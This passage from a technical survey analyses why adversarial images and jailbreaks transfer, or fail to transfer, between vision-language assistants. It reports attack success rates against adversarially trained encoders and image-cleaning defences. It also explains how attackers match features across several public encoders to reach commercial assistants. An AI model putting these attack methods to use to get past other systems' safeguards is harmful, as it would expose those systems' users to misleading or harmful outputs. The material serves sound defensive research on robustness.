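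Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts did transfer consistently between closely related models, often with no loss of success. They tested 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which they made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving checkpoints along the way.

They compared the models' representations of 100 texts in two ways. Average cosine similarity measures how closely two models' vectors for the same text point in the same direction. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' patterns of similarity among the 100 texts.

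| Pair of models | Average cosine | CKA | Soft prompts transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Yes, consistently |
| Independently developed | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost never |

Some independent models thus had almost perfect CKA, yet soft prompts didn't transfer between them. The theorem predicts this, because rotating all of a model's vectors leaves the similarities among them unchanged. In the quarter-turn example, CKA would be 1 while the cosine between the two networks' vectors would be 0 for every image. A high CKA score is therefore no evidence that an activation change will transfer.

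*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the representations in a pretrained Llama 2 model predicted whether an ordinary text jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned version of the model, with about 75% accuracy from the 15th layer onward.

### Applying the theorem to assistants

In an adapter-based assistant, a pixel change reaches the language model as a change to a set of vectors. Gupta and colleagues compare its effect to that of a brain implant and conclude that image jailbreaks should behave like direct activation attacks.

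This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem alone. A direct activation attack adds the same vector to both models, while an adversarial image produces a different change in each assistant, because each has its own encoder and connector. If the second assistant were an exact rotated copy of the first, its change would be rotated too, and the jailbreak would transfer perfectly. The conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that different connectors turn the same pixel change into vectors with unrelated effects.

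Two experiments bear on that claim. Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors that several Prismatic assistants produced for 100 small photos and found that no pair of assistants had similar vectors just after the connector. In the last layer of the language model, however, assistants built on the same language model had very similar vectors. The dissimilarity after the connector is weak evidence by itself, since the language models evidently compensate for it when the photo is ordinary.

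In the other, more direct experiment, Gupta and colleagues bypassed the connector by optimizing changes to its output vectors, then gave the altered vectors to other assistants' language models. These jailbreaks did transfer. So the language models responded alike to the same vectors, and the obstacle for an image is getting two different connectors to produce them. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak failed to transfer between assistants with identical starting parts but different connector training. Because Gupta and colleagues' experiment edits the vectors directly, it doesn't give an attacker a way around this obstacle.

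Gupta and colleagues optimized text suffixes, with no image, on pairs of Prismatic assistants and tried each suffix on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher on assistants with a related language model. A 2026 version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, attributes the difference between text and image transfer to text entering through a shared tokenizer, while images enter through connectors that differ from model to model. It suggests that these mismatched connectors are a natural defense. If so, the defense is an unintended result of training the models separately, and an assistant loses it when an attacker can optimize on near-copies of that assistant.

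Early-fusion models would be a good test of this account. If two versions of Chameleon convert images into tokens from the same vocabulary, then on this account image jailbreaks should transfer more easily between them than between adapter-based assistants. Rando and colleagues found no transfer, but the larger Chameleon model they tested refused nearly everything. Gupta and colleagues tested only adapter-based models.

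Gupta and colleagues also list other differences between the failed jailbreaks and the image attacks that transfer, but consider it unclear which matters most. Some successful attacks use recognizable content, some aim for toxic text instead of compliance, and some are made for one request instead of many.

### Why the theorem doesn't rule out feature-level attacks

A feature-level attack produces an altered image, and the theorem's result for pixel changes doesn't depend on which loss the attacker used to find them. The theorem even gives a reason to expect feature matching to transfer. Suppose the attacker has moved an image x′ close to a target image t in the surrogate's features. In the second network, the distance between them is

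‖Q⁻¹φ(x′) − Q⁻¹φ(t)‖ = ‖Q⁻¹(φ(x′) − φ(t))‖

If a rotation Q maps the first network's features to the second's, the two images are exactly as close in the second network as in the first, because rotations preserve distances. An attack that gives two images similar features therefore transfers even if the attacker doesn't know Q, but an attack that adds a fixed vector to the features does not.

Real encoders come close to this idealized case. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026; the first author is a different Gupta) compared independently trained CLIP models with each other, and CLIP with two similar encoders, SigLIP and FLAVA. The cosine similarity between two encoders' vectors for the same image was near zero. Fitting a single rotation to the centered vectors raised it to between about 0.8 and 0.9. A rotation fitted on images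 also aligned the models' text vectors, and images from 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit a rotation that worked on other classes.

The difference is mostly a rotation because CLIP learns only from the angles between image and caption vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those angles unchanged. Each training run can therefore end up with an arbitrary orientation.

*Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) found the same relationship with a different test. Simple readouts of individual dimensions in one CLIP model scored 0.28 when applied to another, and 0.92 after a single rotation aligned the two models' spaces. As in the theorem, a fixed direction transfers poorly between models without such an alignment.

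Both studies used ordinary images. Adversarial images may exploit whatever the rotation fails to capture, which would explain why attacks work much better when they match features in several encoders instead of one.

### Gradient alignment

An older theory explains transfer by comparing the directions in which each model is most vulnerable. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, assume that a small change δ affects the target's loss roughly linearly. If the attacker limits the total size of the change to ε and follows the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

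ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the target's gradient with respect to the pixels and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. (Here the attacker wants the loss to rise, as in an untargeted attack.) With ε = 0.5 and a gradient of length 2, an attack made on the target itself would raise its loss by 1. An attack from a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's would raise it by 0.3.

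Demontis and colleagues identified the variability of the surrogate's loss as another factor in transfer. If retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample of similar data would greatly change its loss, an attack on it probably exploits chance features of its training. Their experiments on handwritten digits, malware and faces supported the theory, but most used models much smaller than today's assistants.

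The transfer ratio R in the rotation theorem measures gradient alignment. The gradient of the output with respect to the features is w in the first network and Qᵀw in the second, and the cosine between them is R. The two networks have identical gradients with respect to the pixels, so the cosine there is 1. The theorem is therefore consistent with the older theory and differs only in where the gradients are measured.

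How well a surrogate works depends on its smoothness as well as its alignment. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) examines why slight adversarial training makes a classifier a better surrogate while heavy adversarial training makes it a worse one. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, meaning its gradient changes less between nearby images, but it also makes that gradient less aligned with those of ordinary models. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment only when the training is slight.

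*TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on transfer and shows that the gap between them narrows as models become smoother. Gradient alignment therefore predicts transfer better for smooth models than for rough ones.

Gradient alignment is consistent with attacks on image descriptions transferring better than jailbreaks, if different assistants' pixel gradients align well for descriptions and badly for compliance. But it doesn't explain why the gradients would align this way. It also describes only small steps from one image, whereas attackers take many steps and may reach images where the linear approximation no longer holds.

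### Flat regions of the loss

An image lies in a flat region if the attack still works after small changes to its pixels. Attackers look for such images because another model's loss may resemble a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's. FORCE applies this idea to jailbreaks, with small gains.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, proved a bound that shows when flatness should help. In simplified form:

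attack error on targets ≤ attack error on surrogates + sharpness + difference between surrogates and targets

The last term covers only differences that affect the attack. Making the region flatter reduces the sharpness term but doesn't change this one, so flatness can't guarantee transfer to a very different model. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), for example, a flatness-seeking attack called RAP fooled the convolutional MobileNet on 89.1% of images but a vision transformer on only 23.7%. PGN, a stronger attack of the same type, reached 85.9% and 50.7%.

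In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute poor transfer to differences between models' decision boundaries and features. They search for attacks that remain effective when the surrogate varies.

Under Zheng and colleagues' bound, jailbreaks fail to transfer because assistants with different connectors differ too much in the ways that affect compliance. Misperception attacks transfer because several open encoders together represent the hidden one fairly well. This description is consistent, but again it doesn't explain why the difference should be large for jailbreaks and small for misperception. Flatness is unlikely to be the main cause, since DI, which has no loss on the features, provided most of FORCE's improvement.

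### Convergence of representations

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even if they learned from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues warn that if it is true, activation attacks that fail today might transfer between future models.

Some of the evidence for convergence was an artifact of measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores tend to rise as networks get wider or deeper, whether or not the networks have learned the same things. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores computed after shuffling the matching between inputs. The apparent convergence in measures of overall structure then largely disappeared. CKA is one of the measures that lost its trend,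 according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). Models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors are.

None of these measures tests the condition in the theorem. Two models could have exactly the same neighbors and distances but vectors that point in unrelated directions, because a rotation preserves both neighbors and distances. Convergence on these measures would help feature-level attacks on pixels transfer, since those attacks depend on images being close to one another. It wouldn't make direct activation attacks transfer unless the models' coordinates were also aligned.

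There is better evidence that similar models share text jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) gave 20 open language models 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and used GPT-4o mini to score them. To measure how similar two models were, they found the 100 nearest neighbors of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model, then divided the number of prompt-neighbor pairs found in both models by the number found in either. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbors for every prompt, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

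Jailbreaks that were strong on one model usually worked on another very similar model, but transfer between less similar models ranged from weak to strong. The relationship was tighter for models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately increased the similarity. They trained one model to imitate another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, and included the imitating model's own refusals in the training data so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In the pair that changed most, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks from the imitating model transferred better to the model it imitated after this training. This suggests that similarity causes transfer, but imitation changes a model's replies as well as its representations, and either change could be responsible.

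A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones. The persona prompts use ordinary language, which may rely on what models have in common, while a cipher depends on each model's quirks. Similarly, readable text in images tends to transfer better than optimized noise.

Convergence explains well why misperceptions transfer widely, but on its own it predicts more transfer of image jailbreaks than is observed. If language models are similar enough to share text jailbreaks, and encoders are similar enough to share misperceptions, one might expect image jailbreaks to transfer too. A fuller explanation must also include the connector between the encoder and the language model.

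*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) offers another explanation. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. An image jailbreak might exploit an overlap between visual features and those involved in refusal, but whether two assistants share that overlap would again depend on their connectors.

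### Why misperception transfers and jailbreaks mostly don't

The most plausible explanation of the gap combines these accounts: encoders share the content of images, but assistants don't share the visual directions that happen to suppress refusal. This is an inference from the results above. None of these studies measured those directions across assistants. (Researchers have measured refusal directions inside language models, but that is a different question from which visual features move a model along them.)

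An invented example shows how the two goals could come apart even when two assistants have the same encoder. Suppose it produces three features, one for cats and two for fine texture. Each row gives the weights with which the features affect an outcome, after passing through the connector and language model:

| Outcome | Assistant A | Assistant B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a cat | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 1) | 0.94 |
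| Complies with a harmful request | (0, 3, 1) | (0, −1, 3) | 0 |

Both developers trained their assistants to describe cats correctly, so the cat feature has a large weight in both, and an attack along A's weights for "cat" is 94% as effective on B as on A. The texture features affect compliance only by accident, and they do so differently in each assistant, so an attack along A's weights for compliance has no effect on B.

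The same picture explains why attacking several models at once helps with one goal and not the other. Suppose that any two models' weights have a cosine of ρ, and the attacker follows the average direction of n surrogates. If all the weights have the same length, the attack's effect on a new model, as a share of the greatest possible, is

nρ / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this value is 0.50 for one surrogate and 0.67 for eight, because averaging reinforces what the surrogates share. With ρ = 0, it stays at zero however many surrogates the attacker adds. An attack on eight such surrogates still has 1/√8, or 35%, of its full effect on each of them, which may be enough to jailbreak them all. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern. Their images jailbroke every model in an ensemble of eight and none outside it, except when the models were near-copies.

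Universality alone doesn't seem to prevent transfer. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues made a single perturbation that deceives various CLIP encoders, and assistants built on them, across many images and tasks. However, a universal jailbreak has to work on many requests rather than many images.

The explanation also allows for exceptions such as Yang and colleagues' image. Its features imitate a written instruction, so they have a meaning that assistants learn to recognize. Whether an assistant then obeys depends on its safety training, which may be why the image added little on Llama 3.2 Vision.

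Researchers could test the inference on assistants that share an encoder by computing the gradient of each outcome with respect to the encoder's features and comparing these gradients between assistants. The inference would be supported if the cosine similarities were high for descriptions and near zero for compliance. If they were equally high for both, the connectors would not explain the gap, and weak optimization would be a more likely cause of the failed jailbreaks.

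## Experiments with adversarially trained vision encoders

Training an assistant's vision encoder on attacked images can make the assistant much harder to mislead with small pixel changes. It also weakens image jailbreaks, but at best the assistant still complies with harmful requests as often as it does without an attack. The encoder usually captures somewhat less visual detail after this training. The tests below all use open assistants from 2023, mostly the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

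### An inner attack and an outer correction

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. In the inner step, the trainer attacks the current network, usually with a few steps of PGD, to find the most damaging change δ within the budget. In the outer step, the trainer adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on the attacked image:

minimize over θ: average over images of [ max over δ within ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

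Here y is the correct answer for image x. The trainer has to repeat the attack for every batch of images, because a change that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. The first methods for CLIP therefore briefly fine-tuned the already trained encoder.

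Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced one of these methods, TeCoA, which relies on text labels. The trainer writes a caption for every class in ImageNet, such as "A photo of a dog", and uses CLIP's own text encoder ψ to turn each caption tₖ into a vector. The loss for a photo of class y is

−log [ exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) ], with sₖ = cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(tₖ))

where φ is the image encoder. The inner attack pushes the dog photo's vector away from the dog caption and toward the others, and the outer step pulls it back. Mao and colleagues used a budget of only 1/255 and a two-step attack, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). Later studies mostly use stronger settings from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, who attacked with ten steps at 2/255 or 4/255.

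Schlarmann and colleagues also proposed an alternative called FARE, which needs no labels or captions. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and train the new one to minimize

max over δ within ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

FARE's inner step is a feature-level attack. Like Naseer and colleagues' attack on classifiers, it maximizes a feature distance, but it measures that distance from the original encoder's vector for the clean photo. The outer step then trains the encoder to resist the attack.

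An encoder trained this way should also resist output-level attacks. In an adapter-based assistant, a pixel change can affect the reply only by changing the encoder's features, so if no change within the budget moves the features far, the attacker has little influence on the later stages. The training doesn't guarantee that the features will stay close, since it only reduces the movement that a ten-step attack can find on the training photos.

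### When the connector needs retraining

A FARE encoder can replace the original because the rest of the assistant should receive nearly the same vectors as before. The attack budget allows a perturbation of zero, so if the loss fell to zero, φ(x) would equal φ₀(x) on every clean photo, and the connector and language model could stay as they are. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, and the assistant gets somewhat worse at ordinary tasks.

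TeCoA gives no such assurance, for two reasons. First, its loss involves only the ImageNet captions, so the encoder may distort anything those captions don't cover. On a dataset of car models, CLIP's accuracy without an attack fell from 77.9% to 37.9% after TeCoA and to 63.8% after FARE, both at 4/255. Second, TeCoA's loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. If the original vector is (3, 4) and the fine-tuned encoder produces (6, 8), TeCoA's loss doesn't change, while FARE's distance term is 3² + 4² = 25. LLaVA's connector does use vector length, so it would receive inputs twice as large as those it was trained on. Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the connector could fix the length problem but not the distortion.

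A developer who replaces CLIP with a different encoder, rather than a fine-tuned version of CLIP, has to train a new connector, because the old one was trained on CLIP's vectors.

Schlarmann and colleagues computed FARE's loss only on the single vector that summarizes the image, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. They found that including all the vectors in the loss took more memory and brought no improvement, so the protection evidently extends to the patch vectors, although the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

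### FARE's results against wrong descriptions

Schlarmann and colleagues swapped the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining anything else. They attacked the whole assistant with an output-level loss that made correct captions and answers less likely. The caption scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers, first to general questions about photos and then to questions about text in photos. The number in an encoder's name is the perturbation budget used in training, so FARE-4 was trained at 4/255.

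| Encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: 4/255 | General: clean | General: 4/255 | Text: clean | Text: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

FARE-4 is far better than plain CLIP under attack, but the attack still removes more than half of its performance on each task.

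Adversarially trained encoders did much better against targeted attacks, in which the image must make LLaVA produce an exact sentence, such as one containing a website link. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 photos each, with 10,000 steps per attack. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack always succeeded against plain CLIP and never against FARE-4 or TeCoA-4. They conclude that such stealthy attacks "are no longer possible" with their new encoder, FARE, but this holds only for the budgets they tested. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with ten photos per sentence and a budget of 16/255, which is usual in attacks on commercial assistants. The attack succeeded 65.0% of the time against FARE-4 and 26.7% against TeCoA-4.

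TeCoA's lower rate may not be an advantage. Even at 4/255, where no attack succeeded, its captions matched the photos less well than FARE's (65.2 compared with 80.4). Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA gains robustness partly by making the assistant rely less on the image.

*Sim-CLIP* (2024), another method for fine-tuning CLIP without labels, reports caption scores up to 7.6 points higher than those of earlier robust encoders at a perturbation size of 8/255. An independent comparison by Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) in *Robust-LLaVA* didn't reproduce this lead. They measured caption scores of 15.0 for Sim-CLIP and 18.0 for FARE at the same perturbation size, though Sim-CLIP was slightly better at answering questions under attack.

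### Adversarial training on web-scale data

FARE trains for two passes through ImageNet, which takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Much longer adversarial training on far more varied images gives better results. For Robust-LLaVA, Malik and colleagues took two large encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on web data and then on ImageNet, and trained a new connector and the language model to work with them. Under perturbations of up to 4/255, the model with the larger encoder scored 76.6 on captioning, compared with 35.1 for the model with FARE-4.

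A follow-up, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), compared more encoders inside LLaVA-1.5. AdvXL-H is one of the two encoders from Robust-LLaVA. The AdvXLCLIP encoders had the web training but not the ImageNet stage, and AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the original CLIP.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions: clean | Captions: 8/255 | Text questions: clean | Text questions: 8/255 |
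|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE-4 | Brief, ImageNet | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | Brief, ImageNet | 106.8 | 15.0 | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Full, ImageNet only | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvXL-H | Web, then ImageNet | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Web | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |

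The comparison between AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H is the most informative one about accuracy. They have the same design, but the one with the extra ImageNet stage correctly answers only half as many questions about text. A good part of this loss seems to come from fine-tuning on a thousand object categories, where reading hardly matters, so making an encoder robust may not in itself lose much detail.

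All the attacked scores in this table come from a strong attack that uses several correct captions as labels and is then run again on the images it failed to break. FARE-4 had a caption score of 17.9 under this attack but 48.6 under a single run of the weaker version at the same budget, so testing only with the weaker attack would have made it look almost three times as good.

Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder adversarially from scratch on several billion image samples, raising the perturbation budget to 8/255 in the last stage. With this encoder, LLaVA scored 120.1 when captioning clean images and 76.4 under attack at 8/255. With FARE-4, it scored 106.8 and 30.4 in the same tests. Their encoder is also larger than the FARE encoder and uses higher-resolution images, which accounts for some of the difference.

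They then applied adversarial training to the whole assistant. The inner attack changes the photo to make the assistant predict the wrong next word, and the outer step trains the assistant to predict the right one. Training with a budget of 8/255 raised accuracy on general questions under attacks of the same size from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photos from 74.8% to 69.5%. In the 16/255 test with exact sentences, the attack succeeded 3.3% of the time.

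This second stage needs a robust encoder. Wang and colleagues report that the model "completely crashed" when they tried the stage on plain CLIP. When Malik and colleagues tried the same in 2026, average clean caption scores fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strong attack were still zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the average score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 for captions and from 25.9% to 30.2% for questions. It worked best when they froze the encoder and trained only the connector and language model.

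### What robust encoders fail to see

The brief fine-tuning methods lose the most accuracy on tasks that depend on small details. Assistants with these encoders read text less well and more often report objects that aren't there. On a standard test for such false reports in Malik and colleagues' 2026 study, LLaVA scored 86.4 with plain CLIP, 77.1 with FARE-4 and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L (higher is better).

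The adversarially trained encoders were also more sensitive than plain CLIP to fog and low contrast. As fog in the test photos went from the mildest to the most severe level, caption scores fell 14% with plain CLIP, 84% with FARE-4 and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. When the researchers reduced contrast instead, scores fell about 94% with both adversarially trained encoders and 31% with plain CLIP. But heavy JPEG compression hurt them less than it hurt plain CLIP.

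In both studies, Malik and colleagues tried to recover the detail by giving the assistant both a robust encoder and an ordinary one. Adding plain CLIP to the larger Robust-LLaVA encoder nearly doubled accuracy on text questions, from 24.3% to 46.2%. But because the attacker can work through the weaker encoder, the caption score under a single-run attack at 4/255 was 18.1 with both encoders, compared with 93.2 with the robust encoder alone.

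### Transfer within and between encoder families

Assistants with the same encoder tend to share its mistakes. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images to attack OpenFlamingo, which has the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different connector and language model. When tested on LLaVA, the images cut its caption score from about 115 on clean photos to 25.5. They did almost no harm when LLaVA had a FARE encoder instead.

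The 2026 study instead keeps the language model fixed and changes the encoder. The table gives LLaVA's caption scores at 8/255. Rows show the encoder the researchers used to make the images, and columns show the encoder in the target model.

| Images made on | CLIP | FARE-4 | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.3 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
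| FARE-4 | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial images transfer well within an encoder family but little between families, even though the language model is the same throughout. The claim about transfer between families is well supported, since images made on CLIP or FARE-4 barely affect the two AdvXL models. Sharing a language model therefore helps the attacker very little.

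The first half is less well supported. Within the CLIP family, images made on FARE-4 seriously harm plain CLIP's performance, but images made on CLIP barely affect FARE-4. AdvXL-H images lower the score of their sibling AdvXL-G by 15 points, but they lower the score of FARE-4, from the other family, by 21. On general questions, though, images made on the AdvXL models affect each other's performance slightly more than that of the CLIP models. The surrogate's robustness seems to matter at least as much as its family. An image that changes a robust encoder's features has to rely on patterns that are harder to ignore, and those patterns may affect other encoders too. This probably also explains why adversarially trained surrogates helped attackers in the classifier benchmarks.

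If a product contains an unmodified public encoder, an attacker can make images that the product will misdescribe without access to the product or its language model. The attacker only needs to download the encoder, and the images may work on every other product that uses it. Replacing CLIP with a public robust version stops images made on CLIP, but the attacker can also download the robust version and optimize images on that.

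A private or unusual encoder offers some protection, though less than the table suggests, because each of these images was made on a single surrogate encoder. Attackers of commercial assistants match features in several encoders at once and succeed without knowing which encoder the target has. Malik and colleagues ran one such test with images made on five ordinary encoders at 16/255. LLaVA still named the main object 10 to 12 percentage points more often with the AdvXLCLIP encoders than with the best of the earlier robust ones.

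The transfer tests all measured descriptions and answers, but jailbreaks behave differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images usually failed to transfer, even between assistants that share an encoder.

### Jailbreak rates

Some of the protection against misperception does extend to jailbreaks. Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' attack directly against LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder and counted harmful replies to 40 requests:

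| Encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA-4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE-4 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

The robust encoders cancel nearly all of the attack's effect at perturbations up to 32/255, eight times the training budget, but much of it returns at 64/255. An assistant that complies with a third of harmful requests without an attack will still do so with a robust encoder, because neither TeCoA nor FARE trains it to refuse. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because researchers are still developing jailbreak attacks.

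The 2026 study counts toxic replies to about 1,200 text prompts instead of compliance with harmful requests. An automatic classifier judged the replies.

| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE-4 | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, assistant also trained adversarially | 196 | 252 | 261 |

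At a budget of 16/255, every robust encoder cuts the number of toxic replies by more than half. Web-scale training has a much smaller advantage at this budget than it did for captions. AdvXLCLIP-L kept about three times as much of its caption score as FARE-4 did at 8/255, but it produced only a fifth fewer toxic replies than FARE-4 at 16/255. The gap widens at larger budgets, where AdvXLCLIP-L's number of toxic replies holds steady while FARE-4 ends up producing more than plain CLIP.

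The table has no row for an ordinary image, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining replies the attack caused. The counts for plain CLIP also don't rise with the budget, which suggests that the attacker doesn't always find the best image. Small differences between rows may therefore not mean much.

The labels also differ between papers. The Robust-LLaVA paper reports the same counts for CLIP, FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4 that appear here under 64/255, but gives the budget as 128/255. It also attributes the 272 to AdvXL-H, not AdvXLCLIP-L. At least one of the papers presumably has the wrong labels, so the results at 64/255 and 128/255 are less reliable than those at 16/255.

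### Unlimited changes and readable text

These jailbreak tests limit changes to 128/255, which lets every pixel value move by half of its full range. They don't test images changed without a limit, although a user who wants to jailbreak an assistant has no reason to limit the changes. Adversarial training gives little reason to expect protection against such images, because it trains the encoder on small changes to ordinary photos, and an image changed without a limit may not be close to any photo.

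Readable text is harder to defend against because it involves no pixel attack. Malik and colleagues tested Robust-LLaVA on HADES, an attack that moves the harmful part of a request into the picture as text and adds a generated harmful image. A judge model scored the replies to 600 instructions. The middle column gives each model's clean accuracy on questions about text in photos.

| Encoder | Text questions | HADES success |
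|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.1% | 62.4% |
| FARE-4 | 33.4% | 55.9% |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 24.9% | 55.8% |
| Robust-LLaVA, larger encoder | 24.3% | 48.1% |
| Robust-LLaVA, smaller encoder | 25.1% | 45.4% |

Every robust encoder lowers the attack's success rate, but each also makes the assistant worse at reading text in images, and it can't follow instructions it can't read. Poor reading doesn't fully explain the drop, since the assistant with Sim-CLIP-4 reads about as badly as the Robust-LLaVA models but complies more often. Still, some of the improvement probably comes from lost visual detail and would disappear with an encoder that preserved it. The AdvXLCLIP encoders would be a good test of this because they read nearly as well as CLIP.

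Robust encoders may also push attackers toward using visible text. When Wang and colleagues attacked their most robust assistants at 16/255 to force an exact sentence, parts of that sentence seemed to become visible in the image, apparently because faint noise no longer worked and writing the words was the next best option. Cui and colleagues also saw text-like patterns emerge in their transferable jailbreak image. Wang and colleagues suggest adding pictures of text to the adversarial training. But an assistant must still read signs and documents correctly, so the training would have to change what it does with the words, which is closer to refusal training than to anything an encoder can learn by itself.

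## Experiments with input cleaning, smoothing and detection

A developer who can't retrain an assistant's vision encoder can still process images before they reach it. Cleaning alters every image slightly to try to destroy any perturbation. Smoothing runs the model on many altered copies of an image and takes a vote, and detection looks for signs of an attack so that the assistant can refuse the image. Cleaning usually takes the least compute, but in a recent test on commercial assistants, the strongest misperception attack still worked more than half the time whichever cleaning method was used.

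### How cleaning might remove a perturbation

Cleaning methods exploit the fact that perturbations often contain fine noise that changes from pixel to pixel, while most of a photo's visible content varies more smoothly.

JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mix of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely. This may remove a faint, fine-grained perturbation while leaving the subject of the photo recognizable.

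Bit-depth reduction rounds color values to fewer levels. With 4 bits per color channel, there are 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. Red values of 120 and 124 both become 119, so a change from 120 to 124 disappears. A change from 120 to 136 survives because 136 stays at 136. Rounding can also enlarge a change, because 127 becomes 119 while 128 becomes 136.

A 3-by-3 median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of the nine in the block centered on it. It removes a single altered pixel among unaltered neighbors but has little effect on a patch in which every pixel has changed by the same amount. Total-variation minimization produces a similar image with smaller differences between neighboring pixels. Developers can also train a network to clean the image. ComDefend compresses and rebuilds the image, and DISCO predicts each clean pixel from its surroundings.

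Diffusion purification adds enough noise to an image to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures in small steps. If too little noise is added, the perturbation remains. If too much is added, the generator may get details wrong, such as the words on a sign.

### Misperception attacks after cleaning

Jia and colleagues applied six cleaning methods to finished adversarial images and sent the results to the six commercial assistants from their main tests. The table gives average success rates, with 100 image pairs per assistant.

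| Cleaning method | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| 4-bit color | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimization | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

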